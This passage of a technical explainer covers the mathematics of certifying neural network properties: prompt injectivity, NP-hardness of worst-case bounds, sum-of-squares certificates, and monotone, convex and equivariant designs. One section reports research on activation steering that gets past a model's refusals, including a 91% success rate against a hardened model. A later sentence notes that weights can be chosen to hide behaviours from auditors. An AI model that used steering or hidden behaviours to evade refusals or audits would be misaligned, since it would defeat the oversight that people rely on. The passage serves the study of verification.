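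Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states at the last token. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum length, smooth activation functions and random initial weights. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a function of the weights. This function equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights have probability zero of landing in a set with no volume, and a finite number of gradient descent steps doesn't change that. There are finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*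 (2025) contains a separate proof for transformers at initialisation.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found no collisions. For the ten prompts with the closest states, they then tried every possible next token and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions by trying tokens one position at a time. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly.

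The theorem means a proof can't be shortened by merging prompts that become identical inside the model. If no two prompts share a hidden state, an inner layer has as many cases to check as the input does. To save work, a proof has to group similar prompts and bound the differences between them, as Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs do with simplified sequences.

The theorem has several limits:

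- **It allows exceptions.** Two tokens with the same embedding always collide, and a probability of zero over random weights doesn't certify a particular network.
- **It gives no minimum distance.** In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was only 0.001 apart.
- **It assumes exact arithmetic.** A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more prompts than that at 4,199 tokens, so on a real computer some of them must collide.
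- **It doesn't imply different answers.** The argument extends to next-token probabilities, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows, but the four-integer transformer still has only 64 possible answers for 16.8 million inputs.
- **It covers token sequences, not vectors.** Dividing by length keeps the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart but sends both (1, 1) and (2, 2) to the same point.

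### Activations that no prompt produces

Different prompts produce different activation vectors, but some vectors aren't produced by any prompt. *Steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing requests. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. The prompts can be numbered in a list, whereas the possible vectors form a continuum, so the reachable activations are isolated points.

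Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on steered activations in three small models, and it always failed to find a match at the first token. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally. Prompts containing 32 to 64 examples of compliance did get past refusals, but their activations were further from the steered ones than the plain prompt's were.

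A claim about refusals can therefore be false for activations without being false for prompts. Mishra and colleagues tested a model trained to resist changes to its activations. A simple trick that makes the model start its reply as if it were complying never worked, but steering worked 91% of the time. Other prompts might still succeed. The proof also doesn't rule out a prompt whose activations come close to the steered ones, and since the later layers are continuous, a close enough match would produce nearly the same behaviour.

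Verifiers need a region that contains all the reachable activations. Ladner and Althoff run the model on a sample of rewordings and build a region around the resulting activations, because carrying their synonym hulls through the model layer by layer often produces regions too loose to be useful. The sampled region contains points that no sentence reaches, and it may miss some that sentences outside the sample reach, so a certificate for it doesn't yet cover every rewording. They propose to fix this by proving that each block's outputs stay inside the region assumed for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed region is still about five times too small.

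## Why can a fully known formula still be hard to certify?

We can evaluate a network on one input by running it, but to certify that its output never exceeds some limit, we need to know how large the output gets anywhere in the domain. We can't read that directly from the coefficients, even when we know all of them. An efficient method can find the largest value for some combinations of formula and domain, but complexity theorists have good reason to think that no efficient method exists for others.

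### Finding a bad input and ruling them all out

A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, here the number of digits needed to write down the weights. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that we can check efficiently. "Does some input break this claim?" is typically in NP, because the bad input is the evidence. The class *coNP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has such evidence. "Does the claim hold on every input?" is typically in coNP.

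A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for every problem in NP. *coNP-hard* means the same for coNP, and a coNP-hard problem that is itself in coNP is *coNP-complete*. If finding a bad input is NP-hard, ruling out all bad inputs is coNP-hard. Ruling them out may be harder in one respect, because most theorists believe that coNP-hard problems include some true claims with no short proof.

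These labels mean "no efficient method" only if P, the class of questions with efficient methods, is different from NP. Nearly everyone in the field believes the two are different, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as a major unsolved one at the end of November.

### Quadratics on a sphere and on a box

On vectors of length 1, the largest value of a quadratic xᵀQx is the largest eigenvalue of Q, which standard software computes quickly even when x has thousands of coordinates. Efficient methods can also maximize a quadratic with linear terms over a ball. They let us find the true maximum of 2.91 in the earlier example, where the eigenvalue bound was 3.

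Now let every input range from −1 to 1, so that the domain is a box. This small change makes the problem NP-hard. To see why, take a *graph*, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. The *Max-Cut* problem asks us to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each vertex i an input xᵢ and consider

f(x) = ¼ · Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over the edges.

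Given a graph with one input xᵢ per vertex, a bilinear layer can compute f(x) = Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4, summed over the edges, with one hidden number per edge. Because f is convex, it reaches its maximum over the box −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 at a corner, where each input is 1 or −1. If we put the vertices with xᵢ = 1 in one group and the rest in the other, f equals the number of edges between the groups. Certifying that f never exceeds t on the box therefore means proving that no split cuts more than t edges. A general method for doing this would solve Max-Cut, which is NP-hard.

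The smallest interesting case is a triangle. Two of its three vertices must share a group, so the best split cuts 2 of the 3 edges. The matrix of f has eigenvalues 0, ¾ and ¾. Every point in the box has squared length at most 3, so the eigenvalue bound is ¾ × 3 = 2.25. The bound is sound but loose, because the vectors that reach 2.25, such as (1.22, −1.22, 0), lie outside the box.

We can tighten the eigenvalue bound by giving each input its own multiplier yᵢ. If Σ yᵢxᵢ² is at least f(x) for every x, then f can't exceed Σ yᵢ on the box. *Semidefinite programming*, an efficient kind of optimisation over matrices, finds the multipliers with the smallest sum. *A Computational Study of Exact Subgraph Based SDP Bounds* (2020) reports that this takes a few seconds for a graph with 1,000 vertices. For the triangle, the best multipliers are all ¾, so the bound stays at 2.25.

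Bhardwaj, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collect known results on this bound in *On exactness of SDP relaxation for the maximum cut problem*. If no edge has a negative weight, the true maximum is at least 0.878 times the bound. (For the triangle, the ratio is 0.889.) The bound is exact for many families of graphs, including any graph made by joining every vertex of one graph to every vertex of another of equal size. But deleting a single edge can make the bound inexact, as happens in one of their examples with six vertices. Deciding whether the bound is exact for a given graph with rational edge weights is itself NP-hard.

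Finding the exact answer takes far more computation. A graph with 100 vertices has about 6 × 10²⁹ possible splits. *New bounds for the max-k-cut and chromatic number of a graph* (2015) describes a branch and bound method that adds inequalities to the semidefinite bound and finds the exact answer for graphs of up to 100 vertices.

### A claim that is trivial for tokens and hard for their hull

The convex hull of a vocabulary can cause the same difficulty as the box. Suppose each token has its own coordinate, so that its embedding has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The hull then contains all vectors with no negative entries whose entries add up to 1. Let f(x) be the sum of xᵢxⱼ over the edges of a graph whose vertices are the tokens. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the largest value of f on the hull is

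½ · (1 − 1/ω),

where ω is the size of the graph's largest *clique*, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. With two tokens and one edge, ω is 2 and the formula gives ¼, which matches the maximum of x₁x₂ on the line between two tokens in the previous section.

Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so maximising f over the hull is too. On the tokens, f is always 0, which we could confirm by running the network once per token. The continuous domain makes the problem hard here, although continuous domains usually make the mathematics easier.

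### Cubics and quartics

For polynomials of degree three, even the sphere is hard. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most tensor problems are NP-hard*, use a theorem of Nesterov's about *stable sets*, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. Give each vertex an input xᵢ and each pair of unjoined vertices an extra input yᵢⱼ. If α is the size of the largest stable set, then

√(1 − 1/α) = 3·√(3/2) · max Σ xᵢxⱼyᵢⱼ,

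where the sum runs over the unjoined pairs and the maximum is over all vectors of length 1. Hillar and Lim corrected the constant, which was off by a factor of √2 in earlier publications. We can check their version on two vertices with no edge. The largest value of x₁x₂y on the sphere is 1/(3√3), so the right side is √½, and α is 2, so the left side is √½ as well.

An efficient method for maximising cubics on a sphere would therefore also find largest stable sets, which is NP-hard. Allowing a small error doesn't remove the difficulty, because Hillar and Lim prove that unless P equals NP, no method can achieve every chosen relative error in time polynomial in the problem's size and the inverse of the error. *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* (2022) describes the step from matrices to three-dimensional arrays as a drastic phase transition for most optimisation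 problems. Gaussian averages of these polynomials avoid this difficulty because they have the closed formula given earlier.

At degree four, it becomes hard to tell whether a polynomial is ever negative. Hillar and Lim derive this from a 1987 result of Murty and Kabadi about quadratics restricted to non-negative inputs. We can replace each non-negative input yᵢ with a square xᵢ², which turns the quadratic into a quartic on all real vectors. Combined with the clique formula, this gives a concrete example. The polynomial

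(1 − 1/k)·(Σ xᵢ²)² − 2·Σ xᵢ²xⱼ²,

with the second sum over the edges of a graph, is never negative exactly when the graph has no clique larger than k. For the triangle with k = 2, it equals −1.5 at (1, 1, 1), which exposes the clique of three. Two bilinear layers can compute this polynomial, the first by squaring the inputs and the second by combining the squares. So certifying "this output is never negative" is already hard for two-layer bilinear networks with few weights.

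Convexity is another useful property to certify, because any local minimum of a convex function is a global one. For a quadratic, this takes one check of a matrix. Polynomials of odd degree above one are never convex. Shor's question about degree four appeared on a 1992 list of open problems, and *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2010) showed that deciding convexity is NP-hard in that case. The proof starts from a quartic b(x; y) that is quadratic in both x and y, and adds large multiples of terms such as xᵢ⁴ and xᵢ²xⱼ². The resulting polynomial is convex exactly when b is never negative, which is itself NP-hard to decide. The problem stays hard even when the coefficients are small whole numbers and every term has degree four.

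| Formula | Domain | Finding the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Sphere | Efficient (largest eigenvalue) |
| Quadratic | Box | NP-hard (largest cut) |
| Quadratic | Hull of tokens | NP-hard (largest clique) |
| Cubic | Sphere | NP-hard (largest stable set) |
| Quartic | All real vectors | NP-hard (is it ever negative?) |

Ahmadi and colleagues note that general algorithms exist for all such questions about polynomials and always finish with the right answer. But the algorithms' running time grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs, and in practice they only work for very small problems.

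### Sum-of-squares certificates

A *sum of squares* is a polynomial written as q₁² + q₂² + …, where each q is a polynomial. It can't be negative, and anyone can check the rewriting by multiplying it out. For the triangle, the bound of 2.25 has a certificate of this sort:

2.25 − f(x) = ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + ¾[(1 − x₁²) + (1 − x₂²) + (1 − x₃²)].

Nothing on the right is negative inside the box, so f never exceeds 2.25 there. We can get the exact limit by using squares of higher degree. At the corners of the box,

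2 − f(x) = ⅛(1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)².

Since f reaches its maximum at a corner, this proves that f never exceeds 2 anywhere in the box.

Semidefinite programming can find such certificates automatically, but the matrix it uses grows quickly with the certificate's degree. The matrix has one row for each product of inputs up to half that degree. With 256 inputs, it has 257 rows at degree 2, 33,153 at degree 4 and about 186 million at degree 8, the degree of a three-layer bilinear network.

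Some polynomials are never negative and still aren't sums of squares. Motzkin's classic example is

x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − 3x₁²x₂² + 1.

The polynomial x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − 3x₁²x₂² + 1 is never negative, because the average of x₁⁴x₂², x₁²x₂⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x₁²x₂². But it isn't a sum of squares. Setting either input to zero turns it into 1, so none of the squared polynomials can contain a term in x₁ alone or x₂ alone. The only way left to produce x₁²x₂² is to square an x₁x₂ term, which can't give a coefficient of −3. If we first multiply the polynomial by 1 + x₁² + x₂², which is always positive, the result is a sum of squares. Raising the degree like this often makes the method work, but it requires a larger matrix. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that, unless P equals NP, any efficient test of convexity must give the wrong answer or no answer on some polynomials.

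### Counting critical points

NP-hardness describes a whole family of problems. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) propose a measure of difficulty that depends on the architecture and the weights. They study local robustness for polynomial classifiers, where the goal is to find the distance from an input ξ to the nearest point on the *decision boundary*, the set of points where two classes tie.

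At the nearest boundary point, the line back to ξ meets the boundary at a right angle. Other points can have this property, and mathematicians call all of them *critical points*. From almost any point in the plane, a circle has two critical points, the nearest and the farthest. An ellipse has up to four. The number of real critical points can change with ξ, but if we also count complex solutions, the total is the same for almost every ξ. This total is the *Euclidean distance degree* of the boundary.

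The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the network on ξ to find the predicted class, and choose a rival class. Let B(x) be the difference between their scores.
2. Write the conditions for a critical point as polynomial equations, B(x) = 0 and x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0, where ∇B is the vector of slopes of B and λ is an extra unknown. With n inputs, this gives n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns.
3. Start from an easier system of equations whose solutions we already know. Deform it gradually into the real system and follow every solution along the way.
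4. Discard the complex solutions and record the distance from ξ to the closest real one.
5. Repeat for every rival class. If the smallest distance is more than ε, certify the input.

Step 2 ignores the other classes, which might outscore both tied classes. Alexandr and colleagues prove that ignoring them doesn't change the smallest distance.

The amount of work depends on the number of solutions to follow. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons, each of which raises its weighted sum to the power d, almost every choice of weights gives a Euclidean distance degree of

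d · [1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)], where m is the smaller of n and h.

For d = 2, this limit is only 2m. For d = 3, it is 3·(2ᵐ − 1), which is 45 when m is 4 and 3,069 when m is 10. The limit can be much higher for deeper networks. At degree 8 with 256 inputs, the same kind of formula gives about 3 × 10²¹⁶. Real networks may have far fewer critical points than their limits allow. One network of degree 4 with three inputs and a narrow second layer had 36, compared with a limit of 52.

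Attention without softmax also has far fewer critical points than the general limit. Alexandr and colleagues examined a version with a single set of attention scores, which is a cubic polynomial in the input. With ten input numbers, a general cubic boundary has 3,069 critical points, while the attention boundaries had between 7 and 1,155. When the attention and value matrices had rank one and the input was a single token, the count stayed at 12 however long the token's vector was, because the boundary then depended on only a few combinations of the inputs. These counts were computed for small cases, and there is still no general formula.

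The tests used networks with eight inputs, with 80 test points that had a planted counterexample just inside the allowed distance and 80 that didn't. The algorithm never certified a point with a planted counterexample. Each point took less than 0.06 seconds at degree 2 and between 4.5 and 5.8 seconds at degree 3. The number of critical points didn't fully determine the time. At degree 3, networks with six hidden neurons have 189 critical points and those with ten have 765, but the smaller networks took slightly longer.

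The method is exact in theory, but the software follows solutions numerically. If it lost the path to the nearest boundary point, it would overestimate the distance and might certify an input that isn't safe. This is a plausible risk, since Alexandr and colleagues report that a naive version of their attention computation dropped valid solutions, so they had to design another. Scaling the method to much larger networks is still an open problem.

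### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the difficulty comes from the number of pieces, not the degree. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies two questions about very small networks.

The first is whether a single ReLU layer is *injective*, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. The toy network's hidden layer, with neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), isn't injective because it sends both (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) to (0, 0). A layer is injective exactly when, in every region of the input space, the weight rows of the active neurons determine the input completely. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each neuron uses at most two inputs.

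They also give an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the layer, where d is the number of inputs. It searches for a region where the active rows leave some direction undetermined, adding active neurons one at a time. By Helly's theorem, it needs to consider at most d + 1 candidates at each step. Each choice adds an independent row, so the search is at most d steps deep. The factor (d + 1)ᵈ is 7,776 for 5 inputs and about 3 × 10²⁶ for 20, so a layer with few inputs is manageable even if it has many neurons.

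The second question is ordinary verification, which asks whether a network with one hidden layer and one output keeps that output at or below t for every input in a set S. Earlier hardness proofs required several outputs or an unlimited number of layers. Froese and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-hard for every S that contains a ball, however small.

Their proof uses cuts again, this time in a graph whose edges can have negative weights. From the graph, they build the network

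φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ·[ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)] = Σ wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

summed over the edges. If we set the inputs in one group to 1 and the rest to 0, φ equals the total weight of the edges between the groups. Take a triangle with weights 1 on the edge between vertices 1 and 2, 1 on the edge between 2 and 3, and −3 on the edge between 1 and 3. At (0, 1, 0), the output is 2. Any other input gives a sum of cut weights with non-negative multipliers, so φ is positive somewhere exactly when some cut has positive total weight, and finding such a cut is NP-hard.

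Shrinking the domain doesn't help, because dividing the input by 1,000 only divides the output by 1,000. The input (0, 0.001, 0) still gives a positive output, and we can shift the network so that the same thing happens around any other centre. Local robustness, where S is a small ball, can therefore also be hard to certify. In these hard cases, though, the output at the centre is exactly t. If the output there is well below t, a rough limit on how fast it can change may be enough to certify a small ball.

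For these networks, it is much easier to prove an equality than an inequality. If the hidden neurons have no constant terms, Froese and colleagues have an efficient way to check whether the output is zero everywhere, but checking that it never goes above zero is coNP-hard.

### Transformers on inputs of any length

Running every token sequence up to a fixed length can, in principle, settle any claim about a transformer's behaviour on those sequences. This method does not work when length is unlimited. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that for a class of transformers that theorists commonly study, no algorithm can always decide whether some input makes the network answer "yes". This is because an input of unlimited length can record an arbitrarily long computation, and a fixed transformer can check that record.

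That result relies on exact arithmetic. If the network stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, the question becomes decidable. It is still *NEXPTIME-hard* in some cases, so no efficient method can solve it in general, even if P equals NP. A claim about a language model's behaviour on every input is therefore much easier to certify if it specifies a maximum input length.

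### What hardness does not show about one trained network

A hardness theorem applies to methods that must give the right answer for every network in a given class. It doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to certify. A single claim about a single network has one fixed answer, and the network's weights may have structure that makes that answer easy to find, as the graphs with exact semidefinite bounds do. A sound verifier can also answer "unknown" on hard cases, and practical verifiers rely on this.

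Training is not guaranteed to produce easy cases either. The uneven results for Le and Cao's ten digit classifiers suggest that difficulty depends on the individual weights as well as on the architecture and the task.

Certification is even harder if someone chooses the weights to deceive an auditor, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some networks can contain behaviours that no efficient audit of the weights can find.

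## Which weight constraints guarantee monotonicity, convexity or equivariance?

Checking whether a trained network has a property can be very hard, but a designer can sometimes avoid this by restricting the weights before training. If the restriction gives every layer the property and stacking layers preserves it, the whole network has the property on every input, whatever allowed weights training produces. The certificate is a short proof plus a check that the weights obey the restriction.

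### Monotone networks

A function is *monotone* if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output. A bank might want this from a credit model, so that a higher income never reduces an applicant's score. A network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and its activation function never decreases.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves layer by layer that a network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations is monotone. Let x ≤ y mean that no entry of x is larger than the matching entry of y, and let a layer compute σ(Wx + b). If x ≤ y, each entry of Wy − Wx is a sum of non-negative weights times non-negative differences, so Wx + b ≤ Wy + b for any b. Since σ never decreases, σ(Wx + b) ≤ σ(Wy + b), and the same argument applies to the next layer.

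The constraint need not cover every input. First-layer weights from the other inputs can have any sign, because the proof still works with those inputs held fixed. If the output should fall when an input rises, the designer flips that input's sign.

Ordinary training would make some weights negative. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes two ways to keep the weights nonnegative. One resets negative weights to zero after every training step, and the other computes each weight from an unrestricted number, for example by squaring it.

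Monotonicity makes some later claims easy to certify. If each input lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, a monotone network has its smallest output at l and its largest at u, so running it on those two inputs gives its exact output range. By contrast, maximizing a general quadratic function within such limits is NP-hard.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this to prove that a system such as a road network never reaches an unsafe state. They train a monotone network B to give low values to starting states and high values to unsafe ones, then show that B never rises above a threshold δ as the system runs. To do this, they check boxes of states, each with a bottom corner l and a top corner u. If B(l) is above δ, so is B everywhere in the box, and the box can be skipped because the system can't enter it from a state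 at or below the threshold if the other boxes pass. Otherwise, it is enough to simulate one step from u under the largest disturbance and check that B is still at most δ, since every other state in the box leads to a state no higher. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Their proof assumes that the system itself is monotone, which they infer from its physics, and that any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe.

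### Why non-negative ReLU networks are too limited

A function is *convex* if its value at any point between two inputs is never above the straight line joining its values at those inputs. Along any line, the slope of a convex function never decreases. The *clamp* function

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 after that. It is monotone, but its slope goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so it isn't convex.

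A ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot compute the clamp, since every output of such a network is convex and the clamp is not. Each layer preserves convexity because a non-negative sum of convex functions is convex, and so is the larger of a convex function and zero.

ReLU networks with no negative weights also can't represent some functions that are both monotone and convex. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove this for max(x₁, x₂) in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*. The slope of a ReLU network with respect to x₁ is the sum of the products of the weights along each path of active neurons from x₁ to the output. If no weight is negative, raising the inputs can only switch neurons on, so the slope can't fall. But the slope of max(x₁, x₂) with respect to x₁ falls from 1 at (0.5, 0.2) to 0 at (0.6, 0.9), although both inputs have risen. Bakaev and colleagues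 also show that the average error on the unit square stays above a fixed amount, however large the network is.

One remedy is to add units that take the minimum or maximum of several numbers. Both operations are monotone, so the layer-by-layer proof still works. The clamp can then be written as min(max(x, 0), 1). According to *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022), min-max networks with positive weights can approximate every monotone function on inputs between 0 and 1.

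Another remedy is to use a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. But *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) points out that the resulting networks can represent only bounded functions, and that they are hard to train because the curve is nearly flat at both ends.

Sartor and colleagues prove that bounded activations are unnecessary. They alternate the ReLU, which is flat on the left, with its reflection −ReLU(−z), which is flat on the right. With non-negative weights and at least four layers, such networks can approximate any monotone function. The proof builds a network that fits any finite set of monotone data, sorted by target value:

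1. The first layer separates each point from every later point, using cuts with non-negative weights.
2. The second layer combines these cuts into one region for each point, which contains that point and none of the later ones.
3. The third layer has one unit per point, which is on for that point and all later ones and off for the earlier ones.
4. The output layer adds up the increases in target value for the units that are on. The points are sorted, so no increase is negative.

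A ReLU network is more expressive when all its weights are non-positive than when they are all non-negative. Each layer with non-positive weights is non-increasing in its inputs, so an even number of them gives a monotone function. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) clamps x to [0, 1], and both weights on the variables are −1.

Sartor and colleagues' practical design doesn't restrict the signs at all. It splits a weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, and computes

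W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

When x rises, σ(x) doesn't fall and σ(−x) doesn't rise. Multiplying σ(−x) by negative weights reverses its direction, so neither term can fall. The formula is therefore monotone for every W, so ordinary training methods work unmodified.

### Convex networks

A designer who wants convexity without monotonicity can relax the sign constraint. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the standard design, often shortened to ICNN. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) writes its layers as

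zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + Sₖx + bₖ),

where Wₖ has no negative entries and σ is convex and never decreases, like the ReLU. The matrix Sₖ carries the input x directly to each layer, and its weights can have any sign. The first layer uses only S₀x + b₀.

The output is convex in x because each layer preserves convexity. Suppose every entry of zₖ is convex in x. A sum of these entries with non-negative weights is convex, and adding the affine function Sₖx + bₖ keeps it convex. Call the result g, and let m be the midpoint of two inputs x and y. Since g is convex, g(m) ≤ (g(x) + g(y))/2. Since σ never decreases, σ(g(m)) ≤ σ((g(x) + g(y))/2), and since σ is convex, this is at most (σ(g(x)) + σ(g(y)))/2. The same steps work for any other point between x and y, so σ(g) is convex.

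The network can now compute max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, with the direct connection supplying the last term. Without that connection, it would have to pass x₂ through a hidden layer as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which needs a negative weight after the first layer.

Convexity makes it much easier to bound the output from below than from above. We can efficiently find the smallest output on a box, because every local minimum is global. The largest output is at a corner, but an n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ corners. Finding the right corner is NP-hard in general, because an input-convex neural network (ICNN) with one hidden layer can compute Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, and maximizing that sum over the box [0, 1]ⁿ solves the Max-Cut problem.

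A convex function on the convex hull of a vocabulary reaches its maximum at a token. Its output is therefore at most t on the whole hull exactly when it is at most t at every token, so checking the hull never rejects a bound that holds for the tokens.

ICNNs can compute every convex function made of finitely many linear pieces, but they may need many layers. Bakaev and colleagues prove that an ICNN needs n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. They also cite a recent theorem that an unconstrained ReLU network needs only two, although these may have to be very wide.

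### Convex networks that break the sign rule

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so it is convex, yet one of its output weights is negative. The sign constraint is therefore sufficient for convexity but not necessary. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) works out exactly which networks that break the constraint are still convex.

Every convex network with one hidden layer is an ICNN of the same width or smaller after merging neurons that switch at the same boundary. Suppose a neuron has input weights v and output weight w, and we cross a boundary where it alone switches on. The slope in the direction of v changes by w·‖v‖². A convex function's slope along a line can't fall, so w can't be negative. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is convex despite its negative output weight because both neurons switch at x = 0.

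Two hidden layers allow real exceptions. Gagneux and colleagues give the example

ReLU(−ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1) + ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5).

This network has a weight of −1 in the second layer, but it is convex, and no ICNN with two neurons in each of two hidden layers can compute it. The negative weight does not break convexity, because the slope never falls where x₁ crosses zero. At those points, the outer ReLU on the left is active only if x₂ is above 1, and the one on the right is active if x₂ is above 0.5. The weight of 2 therefore takes effect whenever the weight of −1 does, and the slope rises by 0, 1 or 2.

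The general theorem extends this calculation to any depth. At each point where only one hidden neuron switches, it uses the sum of the products of weights along the active paths from that neuron to the output. If each change of slope comes from a single neuron, the network is convex exactly when none of these sums is negative.

Gagneux and colleagues turned the theorem into a program that checks convexity. The program has to find all the network's linear regions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so it only works for small networks. They ran it on random networks with two inputs and two hidden layers. With two neurons per layer, one in 64 networks satisfies the ICNN constraint, and about four times as many were convex. The ratio more than doubled with each extra neuron, although some of the convex networks that violate the constraint may compute functions that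 an ICNN of the same size could compute.

### Equivariance from tied weights

A function is *equivariant* to a change of its input if the change has a matching effect on the output. For example, if we mirror a photo, a program that outlines the objects in it should return mirrored outlines. If the output stays the same, as a classifier's label should, the function is *invariant*.

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs that should be equivariant to swapping the coordinates. Let

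W = [a, b; c, d] and S = [0, 1; 1, 0],

where S is the matrix that performs the swap. We need W(Sx) = S(Wx) for every x, which means WS = SW. Multiplying by S on the right swaps the columns of W and gives [b, a; d, c]. Multiplying on the left swaps the rows and gives [c, d; a, b]. These are equal exactly when a = d and b = c, so

W = [a, b; b, a].

In each layer, the diagonal weights must share one value, the off-diagonal weights must share another, and the two biases must be equal. The ReLU acts on each entry separately, so swapping the entries before or after it gives the same result. We can therefore move the swap S through the layers one at a time until it reaches the output, which proves that f(Sx) = Sf(x) for every x.

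In general, let g be any change in the chosen set, and let ρₖ(g) be the matrix that describes its effect on layer k. *What is an equivariant neural network?* (2022) gives the condition on each weight matrix:

ρₖ(g)Wₖ = Wₖρₖ₋₁(g) for every g.

The activation function must also commute with ρₖ(g). If this holds at every layer, the whole network is equivariant by the same argument. For shifts along a line, the condition requires each row of W to be a shifted copy of the row above, which makes the layer a *convolution*. As *Meta-Learning Symmetries by Reparameterization* (2020) explains, tying weights in other patterns gives equivariance to other transformations.

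The designer chooses how each transformation of the input acts on the hidden layers, and a poor choice leaves the weights almost no freedom. If every layer has to rotate along with an input in three or more dimensions, each weight matrix can only be a multiple of the identity. The ReLU also limits the choice, because an invertible matrix commutes with it only if the matrix reorders the neurons and multiplies them by positive numbers (Bökman and Kahl, 2023, *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*).

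In the toy network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), flipping the sign of x₂ swaps the values of the two hidden neurons. The output adds these values with equal weights, so it is invariant to the flip, even though ReLU itself doesn't commute with sign flips.

### Must an equivariant network have equivariant layers?

A network can be equivariant without having equivariant layers. In Bökman and Kahl's smallest example, the only hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and its output weight is zero. The network always outputs 0, which is invariant to swapping x₁ and x₂, but the first layer is not equivariant because it uses only x₁. Setting the neuron's input weight to zero makes the layer equivariant without changing the network's function.

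Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that such repairs are always possible if the function determines the weights well enough. They build a second network by putting the change g into the first weight matrix and undoing it in the last. If the original network is equivariant, the second computes the same function. If that function also determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling of hidden neurons, once we remove unused and duplicate neurons, then the two sets of weights can differ only by such a reordering and rescaling. This is how g acts on the hidden layers.

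The required uniqueness holds for networks with the tanh activation and for those that raise each sum to a sufficiently high power. Whether it holds for ReLU networks in general is an open question, since the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z lets them bypass the nonlinearity. The theorem also doesn't cover networks whose layers add their input to their output, as transformers do. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and invertible weight matrices, Bökman and Kahl prove that equivariant networks have equivariant layers.

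Trained networks partly follow the theory. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce images, with a penalty for responding differently to mirrored images. They then predicted the first layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. The typical relative error was 0.029 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU, which satisfies the same bypass identity as the ReLU. After the second weight matrix, which can complete the bypass, the GELU error fell to 0.11. These networks are only approximately equivariant, so the measurements don't certify equivariance on every input.

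### Checking a network trained without constraints

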